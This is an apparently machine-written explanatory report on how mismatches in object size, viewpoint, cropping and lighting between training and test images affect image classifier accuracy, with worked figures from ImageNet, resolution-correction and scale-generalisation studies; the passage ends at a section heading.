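# Train-test mismatch in object size, viewpoint, cropping and lighting, and its effect on image recognition

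## What differs between training and test images, and how it changes accuracy

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and names the object in it, choosing from a fixed list of classes such as "mug", "beagle" or "school bus". Current classifiers learn from a training set, which may hold millions of pictures labelled with the correct class. Developers adjust the classifier's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels, then try it on a test set of pictures that were not used in training. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first answer is correct.

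Accuracy depends on both the model and how closely the test images resemble the training images. A classifier trained on eye-level photographs of large, centered mugs will make more mistakes on mugs that are small, seen from above, half out of the frame, or dimly lit.

Both main kinds of network have this weakness. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, layer after layer, so its response changes predictably when an object moves sideways, but not when the object grows or shrinks. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a network has to learn from data that a large horse and a small horse are the same thing. A vision transformer, the newer design, cuts the image into square patches and learns how to combine information across them. It has even less geometry built in, so it relies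 at least as much on its training examples.

### ImageNet and the habits of photographers

Much of the research on this problem uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became the standard benchmark, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation images instead. The organisers collected the pictures by querying several image search engines in several languages, then paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm that each picture contained the object searched for. They encouraged the workers to accept pictures with clutter and partly hidden objects.

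Even so, photographers tend to put the object in the middle, fill much of the frame with it and shoot it from its familiar side. In an average ImageNet class the object covers 35.8% of the image area, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an earlier benchmark with 20 classes. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, noticed that almost all the mugs returned by a Google image search for "mug" had the handle on the right. Position and pose varied even less in older collections. Ponce, Berg and colleagues, in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, averaged all the pictures in each class of Caltech 101, a popular dataset of the time. Many of the objects were still easy to recognise in the averages, which would have been nearly uniform if positions and poses had varied.

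Checking pictures by hand probably makes ImageNet more uniform. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt the ImageNet classes from a large web collection, selecting pictures by their captions alone. The new pictures varied more within each class, and models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on them. Shirali and Hardt argue that workers who see a picture before accepting it tend to accept stereotypical ones, whereas a caption reveals little about how typical the picture is.

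### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the training and test images. This report covers shifts in four imaging conditions, which can vary without changing what the object is: the object's size in the image the network receives, the viewpoint, the framing (how much of the object and its surroundings the picture includes) and the lighting. Test images are in-distribution if the training set represented their conditions, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

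Changes in imaging conditions are covariate shifts, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates covariate shift from semantic shift, in which the relation between input and label changes, typically because new classes appear. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has a correct label for a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, but not for a fox.

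Class frequencies can also differ between training and test images, even when the classes and imaging conditions are the same. When Shirali and Hardt weighted each class by how often it occurred in their web collection, accuracy fell by a further 5 to 10 points. An experiment on viewpoint or lighting has to keep class frequencies constant to separate the effect of viewpoint or lighting from the effect of class frequency.

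### The accounting identity

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treat the training set and the test set as two mixtures of the same ingredients in different proportions. An ingredient may be a hospital, a region or a camera; here it is an imaging condition. Write z for a condition, p_test(z) for the share of test images taken under it, and a(z) for the model's accuracy on those images. Then

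test accuracy = Σ p_test(z) × a(z), summed over all conditions z.

Overall accuracy is an average over images, so for any model we can calculate it by sorting the images into groups and averaging the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model scores 90% on front views and 50% on top views. On a test set with 95% front views and 5% top views, its accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88%. On a test set with half of each, it is 70%. Someone who saw only these two totals might conclude that they came from a good classifier and a poor one, even though the model is the same.

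A standard benchmark can hide a serious weakness if few of its images test for it. For *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) asked trained annotators to compare each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three typical images of its class and mark the differences. The annotators marked the object as smaller in 2,866 images, the lighting as darker in 515 and as brighter in 95. A classifier that failed on all the darker and brighter images would lose at most 1.2 points of overall accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues also annotated 12,000 training images and found a similar mix of conditions, so the ordinary ImageNet score is close to a pure in-distribution measurement.

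The same study found that a vision transformer with 84% accuracy coped well with changes of pose and brightness, but the test covered only the poses and brightness levels found in ImageNet. Annotators marked a difference in pose for about 80% of the images, but they counted any difference in pose or position from the three typical pictures. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model would recognise a chair seen from directly overhead.

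*Mandoline* (2021) uses the same arithmetic to estimate accuracy on a new, unlabelled test set. It takes the accuracy measured on each group of labelled images and reweights these accuracies to match the groups' proportions in the new set. This works when the groups capture whatever has changed. If the old top views were taken from a stepladder and the new ones from a drone, the old a(z) for "top view" may not apply to the new images.

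### Accuracy under a condition depends on the training mix

So far we have treated the model as fixed, but a(z) depends on training. A model trained on few top views will usually have a low a(z) for top views. A mismatch can therefore affect accuracy through both the mix of images in the test set and what the model learned in training.

Suppose the developers in the example retrain their model on the same number of images, half of them top views, and the new model scores 88% on front views and 75% on top views. (The figures are invented, like those above.)

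| Training images | Accuracy on front views | Accuracy on top views | Test set with 95% front views | Test set with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly front views | 90% | 50% | 88% | 70% |
| Half of each | 88% | 75% | 87.4% | 81.5% |

In the table, each model is more accurate than the other on the test set that resembles its own training set, by 11.5 points on top views and by less than one point on the other set. The original model's accuracy falls by 18 points between the two test sets, but attributing the whole drop to mismatch would overstate its effect. Suitable training recovers 11.5 of those points, and the other 6.5 remain because top views are harder in this example.

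Koh and colleagues argue that the effect of a shift should be measured by holding the test set fixed and comparing a model trained on its conditions with one that was not. In one of their datasets, a model must find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The training photographs come from Europe, and some of the test photographs come from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to pick apart whatever the training, so comparing accuracy between regions would not isolate the effect of the shift. On the same test images, accuracy was 49.6% for a model trained without images from the test regions and 63.3% for a model trained on a set of similar size that included some. This 13.7-point gap comes from the training mix, but it can't be attributed to lighting alone because the variety of wheat and the growing conditions also changed.

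Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a finer division for a model that is already in use. Let P be the training data and Q the test data, and let R_P(z) and R_Q(z) be the model's average error on images with condition z from each. Cai and colleagues construct a shared mix S, which gives most weight to conditions common in both sets, and split the rise in error into three terms:

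error on Q − error on P = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

Here E_S[R_P] means the average of R_P(z) when the conditions occur in the proportions of S, and the other averages are defined in the same way. The first term is large when the test set has more of the conditions that were already difficult in training; giving those images more weight and retraining may be enough. The second term compares training and test images under the same nominal condition, and is large when the test images are still harder, as with the drone and the stepladder. Reducing it requires new labelled images or a better description of the condition. The third term is large when the model does badly on conditions that are common in the test set but rare or absent in training, and it can be reduced by collecting such images and training on them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the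 division between the first and third terms is somewhat arbitrary. The method locates the errors, but finding out how many of them will go away still requires retraining.

### The early demonstration

Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that a classifier can perform much worse on images from a dataset other than the one it was trained on, even when both datasets are meant to represent the visual world. They trained a separate car classifier on each of six datasets, using 500 images with cars and 2,000 without each time, and tested every classifier on all six. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a car above images without one, averaged 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

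Some collections were much easier than others, which can distort single comparisons. A "person" classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other collections than on ImageNet itself (33.9% against 20.7%), mostly because two of them were easy. The averages for cars avoid this problem because each collection is used as the test set equally often in both of the averages being compared.

These results do not show which difference lowered accuracy. Cars in Caltech 101 usually appeared from the side, those in PASCAL from unusual angles, and those in ImageNet were often racing cars. Torralba and Efros also list differences in which scenes the collectors chose, how they applied the labels and which images they used as examples without the object. Viewpoint and framing were part of the cause, but separating their effects from the others took controlled experiments and purpose-built collections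 such as ObjectNet, a test set with random viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds.

The classifiers of 2011 used hand-designed image features, but later work suggests that the problem persists with larger datasets and neural networks. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated another experiment from the same paper, in which a classifier has to name the dataset a picture came from. A modern network was right for 84.7% of pictures from three huge web collections, where guessing gives 33.3%. They took this as a sign that the collections still differ in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this because the collections store their pictures at different resolutions, and resizing leaves faint traces that a network can learn. When they grouped the pictures by content instead, the groups matched the datasets barely better than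 chance. This is a good objection to the dataset-naming result, but it does not affect the loss that Shirali and Hardt measured on caption-selected pictures, which was a loss in recognising objects.

### Three remedies

Either of the identity's two factors can be changed. The easiest approach is to crop, enlarge or brighten each test image before classification, so that it falls under a condition where a(z) is already high. This requires no new labels and often no retraining. The approach works only when software can make the needed change to a finished photograph. For example, software can enlarge a distant mug, but it cannot recover the front of a mug photographed only from above.

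Developers can instead match the training images to the conditions they expect in the test. If they know those conditions in advance, this raises a(z) where p_test(z) is large, but it may lower accuracy under other conditions, as in the drop from 90% to 88% on front views. Torralba and Efros measured how much less useful mismatched training images are. For detecting cars in PASCAL pictures, one training example from another collection, LabelMe, was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example. They estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 LabelMe examples.

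The remaining option, for developers who cannot predict where their model will be used, is to train on images that cover many conditions, including some the test may never use. If the number of images is fixed, each added condition leaves fewer examples of the others, so experiments are needed to show whether matched or varied images work better. Ponce and colleagues report an early result in favour of variety, though it concerns backgrounds rather than any of the four conditions above. A classifier trained on people against randomly shuffled backgrounds did about as well on ordinary photographs as one trained on ordinary photographs. Classifiers trained with a monotonous background, or with none, did worse.

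## Random crops in training, centre crops in testing, and the resulting change in object size

Objects can differ in size between training and test images even when both come from the same collection, because developers usually prepare the two sets differently. For training, the usual step is a random resized crop, in which software picks a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and resizes it to a fixed square, commonly 224 × 224 pixels. The network receives a different crop each time the photograph is used, which acts like extra examples and makes the originals harder to memorise. For testing, the software takes a centre crop by resizing the whole photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeping the middle 224 × 224 square, where photographers tend to put the object.

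Random training crops and centre test crops produce images of the same dimensions, but the random crop usually magnifies its contents more. In 2019, Touvron and colleagues calculated the difference and found that correcting it raised accuracy. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) describes the same standard settings and adds that other projects use different ones, though typically still with some mismatch.

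### How much larger objects appear in training

Take a square photograph L pixels wide that contains an object r pixels wide. A random crop with sides of σL covers a share σ² of the photograph's area. Resizing this crop to K_train pixels multiplies every length in it by K_train/(σL), so the object's apparent size in training is

r_train = r × K_train / (σL).

At test time the software resizes the whole photograph to K_test_image pixels. Cutting out the centre afterwards does not alter the scale, so

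r_test = r × K_test_image / L.

Dividing the test size by the training size gives

r_test / r_train = σ × K_test_image / K_train.

The object's original size and the photograph's resolution both cancel out. With the usual settings K_test_image / K_train is 256/224, or about 1.14, and σ lies between 0.28 (the square root of 0.08) and 1. The ratio therefore runs from 0.32 to 1.14, which means that an object may appear in the test at a third of its training size, or slightly larger than in training. (The derivation leaves out the varying shape of the random rectangle, which stretches objects a little. One line of the paper also gives the crop's height and width as if σ itself were the area share, but the equations that follow need σ².)

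Suppose the photograph is 500 pixels wide and the object 100. Resizing the photograph to 256 pixels wide for testing makes the object 100 × 256/500 = 51 pixels wide. A training crop with σ = 0.5 is 250 pixels wide and covers a quarter of the photograph. Resizing that crop to 224 pixels wide makes the object 100 × 224/250 = 90 pixels wide. A crop of the whole photograph would make it 45 pixels wide, and the smallest possible crop would make it 158 pixels.

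To find the average ratio we need the average of σ. The software draws the area share σ² uniformly, so large values of σ are more common than small ones, and

E[σ] = (2/3) × (1 − 0.28³) / (1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71.

Multiplying by 1.14 gives 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues report as 0.80. On average, an object appears about four-fifths as large in testing as in training. The gap is wider if we average the sizes themselves, because the smallest crops magnify objects so much. In the example, the mean training size is 70 pixels, and the test size of 51 pixels is 73% of that.

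Touvron and colleagues correct the mismatch by enlarging the test image and its centre crop by the same factor. Enlarging only the intermediate image, from 256 to about 316 pixels, would leave the 224-pixel crop with a smaller part of the scene and might cut off part of the object. Dividing 224 by 0.81 or 0.73 gives a best test resolution between about 277 and 305 pixels.

### The effect of input resolution on the last layers

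Touvron and colleagues studied a side effect of larger test images in ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. Its convolutional layers accept images of any size and produce larger maps for larger images. For a 224-pixel image, the last map has 7 × 7 positions, each with 2,048 features. An average pooling layer averages each feature over the 49 positions, and a final layer turns the averages into class scores.

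At 64 pixels the map has only 2 × 2 positions, and an average of four values varies more than the average of 49 at 224 pixels. It is also more likely to be exactly zero. The network replaces negative values with zero before pooling, so an average is zero only when every value in it is zero. If half of the values were zero and the positions were independent, all four would be zero once in 16 cases, and all 49 almost never. The measured share of zeros after pooling rose from 0.5% at 224 pixels to 29.8% at 64, and the share of values above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. At 448 pixels, where the map has 14 × 14 positions, the pooled values had fewer zeros and varied less than at 224.

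The final layer was trained on averages over 49 positions. At any other resolution, its inputs have a different distribution, even if the earlier layers have extracted the right features. Enlarging the test image therefore corrects the object size but also changes the distribution of these inputs.

### Accuracy at different test resolutions

The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for versions of ResNet-50 that Touvron and colleagues trained at 224 pixels. In the "fixed-scale crops" control experiment, the training software resized each photograph and then cut out a random square of fixed size, so objects had about the same apparent size in training and testing.

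| Test resolution (pixels) | Random resized crops | Random resized crops, then fine-tuning | Fixed-scale crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 41.7% | 28.1% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| 224 | 77.0% | 77.1% | 74.6% |
| 256 | 78.0% | – | 75.2% |
| 288 | 78.4% | 78.6% | – |
| 384 | 77.7% | 79.0% | 71.7% |
| 448 (440 for fixed-scale crops) | 76.6% | 78.4% | 67.1% |

With random resized crops and no fine-tuning, accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, within the range that the calculation predicts. Enlarging the test images up to that point brings objects closer to their usual training size. Beyond it, objects become too large (at 448 pixels the average ratio is 1.62), and the pooled values move further from those the final layer was trained on.

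A larger test image also keeps more of the photograph's detail, which could help a classifier whatever the size of the object, so the peak alone does not prove the explanation. In the control experiment, which uses fixed-scale crops, there is no size mismatch to correct, yet accuracy still rises by 0.6 points between 224 and 256 pixels, so extra detail probably accounts for part of the gain. Accuracy then drops quickly, and at 384 pixels it is 2.9 points below its value at 224, whereas the network trained on random resized crops is still 0.7 points above. The contrast is clearer in networks trained at 128 pixels. Testing them at 224 raises accuracy from 73.3% to 75.7% after training on random resized crops, but lowers it from 70.8% to 69.8% after training on fixed-scale crops. These results support Touvron and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit of larger test images comes mainly from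 the random resized crop.

In the control, the network trained on random resized crops is 2.4 points more accurate at 224 pixels than the one trained on fixed-scale crops, even though only the fixed-scale crops match the test images in scale. The variety of sizes, positions and shapes in the random resized crops improved accuracy more than the scale mismatch reduced it. Developers can keep the varied crops in training and still reduce the mismatch by enlarging the test images, which adds another 1.4 points.

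### Fine-tuning the last layers

Touvron and colleagues first tried to correct the pooled values by fitting a standard statistical curve to the values at the old and new resolutions, then rescaling the new values to fit the old curve. Accuracy did not improve (it was still 78.4% at 288 pixels and 76.5% at 448). A single curve for all 2,048 features may be too crude, since each feature can shift differently.

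Fine-tuning worked better. After the main training, they trained the network further on centre crops of the same photographs at the new test resolution. They changed only the final layer and the last batch normalisation layer, which sits before the pooling and rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread. At 384 pixels this raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0%, and retraining only the final layer gave 78.9%. The best test resolution also rose from 288 to 384 pixels. At 384 pixels the average object appears much larger than it usually did in training, so the extra detail seems to outweigh some mismatch in size once the last layers are adapted to the new input.

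Fine-tuning the last layers recovers much less of the lost accuracy when the training and test resolutions are far apart. On 64-pixel test images, a network trained at 64 pixels scored 63.2%, while one trained at 224 pixels scored 29.4%. Fine-tuning raised the 224-pixel network's score to 41.7%, recovering about 12 of the 34 points. The remaining loss must come largely from the earlier layers, whose filters had learned from larger objects.

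Fine-tuning also saves training time, because small images take less computation. Touvron and colleagues trained a network at 128 pixels, fine-tuned it for 224 and reached 77.1% accuracy after 124 hours on one graphics processor. Training at 224 pixels throughout took 134 hours and reached 77.0%. The saving was larger at higher resolution. Training at 224 and fine-tuning for 384 took 152 hours and reached 79.0%, while training at 384 throughout took 349 hours and reached 78.2%.

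Part of the improvement from 77.0% to 79.0% depends on extra computation at test time, since a 384-pixel image has almost three times as many pixels as a 224-pixel one. The comparison is fairer if the test resolution stays at 224 pixels. In that case, training at 160 pixels instead of 224 raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3% without fine-tuning and to 77.6% with it, and required no extra computation at test time.

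Other networks benefited too. The accuracy of a much larger one, trained on 940 million web images, rose from 85.4% at 224 pixels to 86.4% at 320. On seven collections of finely divided classes, such as bird species and car models, fine-tuning at a higher resolution added between 0.2 and 1.3 points. In a 2020 follow-up, Touvron and colleagues applied the method to EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks. The smallest reached 79.3% without additional training data, half a point above a version that had also learned from unlabelled images. The gains were small for the largest networks, which had lost less accuracy to the mismatch.

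### Vision transformers at higher resolutions

Larger inputs cause a different problem for vision transformers. A common design cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and adds to each a position embedding, a learned list of numbers that marks where the patch was. An 896-pixel image has 3,136 patches, but the model has learned embeddings for only 196 positions. Software can fill in the rest by interpolation, though the interpolated embeddings may not work well far from the training resolution.

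Newer models often use rotary position embeddings, which encode the positions of patches relative to one another. *ViT-5* (2026) introduces a transformer that combines them with learned absolute position embeddings. A large version trained at 224 pixels became steadily more accurate as the test resolution rose from 128 to 384 pixels. An older transformer with only learned absolute embeddings was most accurate near 224 pixels and lost accuracy rapidly at higher resolutions.

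More patches also affect attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of the image. Each patch receives a score s_j, and its weight is

e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k), summed over all patches k.

The weights always add up to one, so each patch tends to get less weight when there are more patches. Bruce (2026) tested the consequences of this in *Spread Too Thin*. Suppose one patch holds half of the weight against 196 others. If its lead in score stays the same and the number of competitors grows sixteenfold, its share falls to 1/17, or about 6%. In this idealised case, multiplying all scores by the ratio of the logarithms of the new and old patch counts, about 1.52, restores the share to one half.

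Spreading attention is not harmful in itself because, as Bruce points out, an enlarged object covers more patches, and their combined weight may stay the same. To test whether it lowers accuracy, he increased the number of patches sixteenfold in eleven public transformers and compared their accuracy with and without the multiplication. When he enlarged the ordinary test crops, which adds patches but no detail, the accuracy of DeiT-S, a small transformer, fell from 79.9% to 31.3%, and the multiplication raised it to 53.2%. The multiplication improved ten of the eleven models in this experiment, and all eleven when he resized the original photographs instead.

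However, no model regained the accuracy it had at the training resolution. The median model recovered 23% of the loss on enlarged crops and 33% on resized originals. This is unsurprising, since objects in these images are four times as wide in pixels as before, so each patch covers a much smaller piece of them, and changing the attention scores does not change what the patches contain. The three models with rotary embeddings also lost between 27 and 57 points on the enlarged crops, so the steady gains of *ViT-5* probably do not extend far beyond the range in which it was tested.

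The causes also differ between models. Some transformers have a few extra tokens, including the class token used to predict the answer, and enlarging an image increases the number of patches but not of these tokens. Bruce tried raising the scores of the extra tokens to restore their share. Four of the seven models he tested improved, including one that had gained almost nothing from the multiplication but gained 19.6 points from this change. The other three lost between 1.5 and 2.2 points.

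### Training at several resolutions

Developers can also train a model on several resolutions from the start, so that it doesn't need correcting later. *Patch n' Pack* (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) did this with NaViT, a vision transformer that accepts images of any size and shape. Ordinary training requires images of identical dimensions because the hardware processes them in uniform batches. NaViT instead packs patches from several images into one sequence and blocks attention between patches from different images. The software picks a random size for each image, keeps its proportions and, in the main training, omits the random resized crop.

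Dehghani and colleagues compared models trained at a single resolution with models trained on a range from 64 pixels up to that resolution, giving each the same amount of computation. The models trained on the range were as accurate or more accurate, even when tested at the single resolution used to train the others. Small images take less computation, so the models trained on the range also processed more images during training. Dehghani and colleagues consider the larger number of examples the main reason for NaViT's advantage over an ordinary vision transformer. The experiment shows that training on varied resolutions works well for a fixed amount of computation, but not how the two approaches would compare for a fixed number of images.

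The advantage carried over to fine-tuning, where one NaViT fine-tuned on sizes from 64 to 512 pixels did as well as separate copies fine-tuned for single resolutions. NaViT also encodes horizontal and vertical positions separately and adds the two encodings. In an experiment with training sizes between 160 and 352 pixels, this method worked better at new resolutions than a table with an entry for every pair of coordinates, probably because many pairs in a large image had never occurred in training.

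FlexiViT, an earlier model that Dehghani and colleagues describe, achieves similar flexibility by varying the patch size. At each training step, the software picks a patch size at random and resizes the weights that convert patches into the model's internal representation. Smaller patches divide the same image into a longer sequence, which preserves more detail but takes more computation to process.

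The crop mismatch also affects networks trained at several resolutions. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* reports that training one network at several resolutions in parallel tends to raise accuracy at the higher ones and lower it at the lowest. By the calculation above, objects in a 224-pixel test image are about as large as those in a 181-pixel training crop, so training on smaller crops helps with larger test images. The lowest resolution gets no such help because there are no smaller crops. Both the gains and the losses shrank when the experimenters reduced the difference between training and test crops, which is consistent with this explanation.

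Two recent families of general-purpose image models change resolution late in training. In one of them, *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10 billion web images with accompanying text, mostly at 256 pixels. For one set of models, they paused at 95% of training, resized the position embeddings and finished at a new fixed resolution. They did this because the usual approach, gently fine-tuning the finished model, did not work well for all model sizes and resolutions. A base-sized model classified ImageNet images with 79.1% accuracy at 256 pixels and 81.2% at 512, without training on ImageNet's labels. The gain reflects both the extra detail in larger images and the model's adaptation to the new resolution, and the comparison does not separate the two.

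The other variant, NaFlex, handles several resolutions with one model. For the last 10% of training, the software kept each image close to its original proportions and sampled the maximum number of patches from five values between 128 and 1,024. A user can then use many patches for a scanned page and few for a simple photograph.

*DINOv3* (2025) presents a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learns from images without labels. Its developers trained it at 256 pixels, then added 10,000 steps of mixed-resolution training, with large crops of 512 or 768 pixels and small ones between 112 and 336. They cite Touvron and colleagues as the source of this added stage. They also randomly scaled the coordinates used in the rotary embeddings by a factor between 0.5 and 2, so that the model would not rely on one patch spacing.

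After the extra steps, accuracy on ImageNet was slightly higher and fairly stable across resolutions. On ObjectNet, accuracy rose at high resolutions, but the shift towards larger images slightly lowered it at low ones, even though the additional training included a range of sizes. *What DINO saw* (2026) offers some visual evidence for varying sizes in training. Maps of the models' internal features separated an animal's head from its body at different input resolutions when the training images had varied in scale, but not otherwise.

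### Multimodal models

Multimodal language models answer questions about images, and many accept images of different sizes. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much these models' answers depend on image resolution. They selected 1,200 questions that can't be answered without the image, each about a picture at least 1,344 pixels high and wide. They then shrank every picture to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer side. The eight models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

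All eight models did worse on small images. Qwen2.5-VL, which processes images at their own resolution, answered 36.2% of the questions correctly at 112 pixels and 59.9% at 1,344. LLaVA-OneVision, which divides large images into tiles and adds a small overview, went from 42.0% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that models that process images at their own resolution reach higher accuracy, while those that use tiles are more stable.

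Their measure of stability is questionable because it adds up all changes in accuracy between neighbouring resolutions, whether up or down. A model that makes good use of extra detail therefore counts as unstable. MiniCPM-o-2.6 never lost accuracy when the resolution increased, yet it has a worse stability score than LLaVA-OneVision because it improved more.

Shrinking a picture also removes information, and no training can make letters legible once the pixels that distinguished them are gone. Most of the loss therefore need not come from a mismatch with the training images. The differences between tasks point to missing detail. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the fitted trend rises by about two percentage points on questions about a picture's general content and by about 46 points on questions that require reading text.

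Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of object size from that of image detail, using Qwen2.5-VL. They first surrounded a 448-pixel image with blank space, which gives the model more patches but no more information and leaves the object's size unchanged. Accuracy rose or fell by no more than about two points. They then enlarged 224-pixel images to 448 pixels with software that also guesses the missing detail. This raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%, compared with 53.2% for originals shrunk to 448 pixels. Enlargement recovered about a third of the difference, and some of that may be due to the guessed detail rather than the larger objects. For this kind of model, matching the apparent size seems to matter less than having the original detail.

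They also fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on spatial questions with images at mixed resolutions. Accuracy on reasoning about particular objects rose from 45.4% to 60.7%, but the changes between resolutions, summed over all tasks, hardly fell (from 0.224 to 0.220). Without a comparison model fine-tuned on the same questions at one resolution, we can't tell whether the mixed resolutions helped or the model just benefited from practice on spatial questions.

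### Whether current training recipes still have the mismatch

The original mismatch remains in recipes for training on ImageNet. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022), an influential recipe for vision transformers, kept the random resized crop for ImageNet because a small transformer lost 0.9 points without it. It also tested on the full height or width of the photograph, whereas older recipes cut away the margins. This change replaces the 256 in the formula with 224, so the average ratio of an object's test size to its training size falls from 0.81 to 0.71, which widens the mismatch.

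Lower training resolutions still helped in that recipe. A base-sized transformer trained at 192 pixels and then briefly at 224 scored 83.5% in tests at 224, against 83.1% for one trained at 224 throughout. In larger models, the smaller images also reduced overfitting, the tendency to learn the training pictures too closely, so the gain does not come only from correcting object size. The old pattern also appeared in Bruce's 2026 experiments. Before any correction to the attention scores, seven of the eleven public transformers were more accurate on originals resized to give twice as many patches as in training than they were at their training resolution.

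On ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times as large as ImageNet, Touvron, Cord and Jégou got better results by replacing the random resized crop with a simpler one. Their method resizes the photograph so that its shorter side fits the training resolution, adds a narrow border and cuts out a square at random, so objects have practically the same scale in training and testing. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, small, base and large transformers scored 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 points higher than versions trained with the random resized crop. Overfitting is less of a danger with so many photographs, so the variety from aggressive cropping no longer made up for the change in object size.

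Many developers of very large models have done the same. NaViT's main training omits the random resized crop, and SigLIP 2 learns to connect whole images with text, partly because altered images might no longer match their descriptions. DINOv3 still learns from random crops of different sizes, but its final training steps cover a wide range of resolutions. The crop mismatch that Touvron and colleagues found in 2019 is absent or much reduced in these models, though they can still make errors on test images with resolutions far outside the training range.

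The results on ImageNet-21k do not show how much of the improvement came from matching object sizes, because the simple crop also makes it less likely that the labelled object is left out. A small random crop may miss the object altogether, and *DeiT III* includes examples of crops labelled "zebra" that contain no zebra.

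## Object sizes that were rare or absent in training

With the usual crops, an object in a test image is never less than about a third of its training size. Distance can change its size much more, since a car 100 metres away appears a tenth as wide as it does at 10 metres. Raising the test resolution, as Touvron and colleagues did, enlarges every image by the same factor, so it cannot correct for object sizes that vary from picture to picture. The network therefore has to recognise objects at sizes that were rare or absent in training.

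### Why resizing is harder than shifting

A convolutional filter is a small grid of numbers, often 3 × 3. At each position in the image, the network multiplies these numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products.

The filter (−1, 2, −1) gives a response of 2 on a bright line one pixel wide, as in the row of pixels 0 0 0 1 0 0 0. If the line moves one pixel to the right, the response moves with it. If the line becomes three pixels wide, 0 0 1 1 1 0 0, the response in the middle falls to −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and the first and last bright pixels each give a response of 1. The filter now picks out the line's two edges. Later layers therefore receive a different pattern, and they need training examples to learn that it also indicates a line.

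Shrinking the row of pixels to its old size restores the original response. So does widening the filter threefold, to (−1, −1, −1, 2, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1), and dividing the result by three, which again gives 2 in the middle of the line. A network is scale-covariant if enlarging the input changes its internal responses only in a predictable way, for example by moving them from a narrow filter to a wide one. It is scale-invariant if its final answer stays the same. Ordinary convolutional networks are covariant to shifts but not to changes in size.

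Jansson and Lindeberg (2021) point out in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* that an ordinary network also has a preferred object size, which depends on the size of its filters, the number of layers and how much it shrinks its feature maps between layers. A network with few layers may be unable to recognise a very large object because none of its units covers enough of the image.

### Training at one size and testing at others

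Jansson and Lindeberg tested how size affects the recognition of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images 28 pixels wide. They resized the digits to between half and eight times their original size and placed them in images of 112 × 112 pixels. Only the digits' size changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of size better than photographs taken from different distances would.

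The study trained an ordinary convolutional network on 50,000 digits of a single size and tested it on 10,000 others at every size. The table gives accuracies from an earlier version, *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales* (2020). Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Size of test digits | Ordinary network, trained at size 1 | Ordinary network, trained at size 2 | Ordinary network, trained at sizes 1 to 4 | Scale-channel network, trained at size 1 |
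|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.8% | 14.4% | 67.3% | 98.6% |
| 0.71 | 96.1% | 22.2% | 93.7% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 53.6% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| 1.41 | 85.4% | 95.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 36.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 40.9% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| 8 | 10.7% | 16.7% | 38.2% | 71.3% |

The network trained at size 1 loses 14 points when digits are 1.41 times as large as in training. At twice the training size it gets most of them wrong, and at four times it does little better than guessing.

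The ordinary network can recognise digits of many sizes if it is trained on them. When the same number of training images was spread over sizes 1 to 4, it scored at least 98.4% at every size in that range. It scored 0.6 points lower at size 1 and 0.9 points lower at size 4 than networks trained and tested only at that size. Training only on a known test size therefore helped very little, while training on the wrong single size could lower accuracy by more than 80 points.

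However, training on varied sizes did not enable the network to handle sizes in general. On digits of size 8, the network trained on sizes 1 to 4 scored 38.2%, while a network trained only on size 4 scored 47.6%. Jansson and Lindeberg also found that training on narrower ranges, 1 to 2 or 2 to 4, did not improve accuracy outside those ranges.

### Networks that apply the same filters at several sizes

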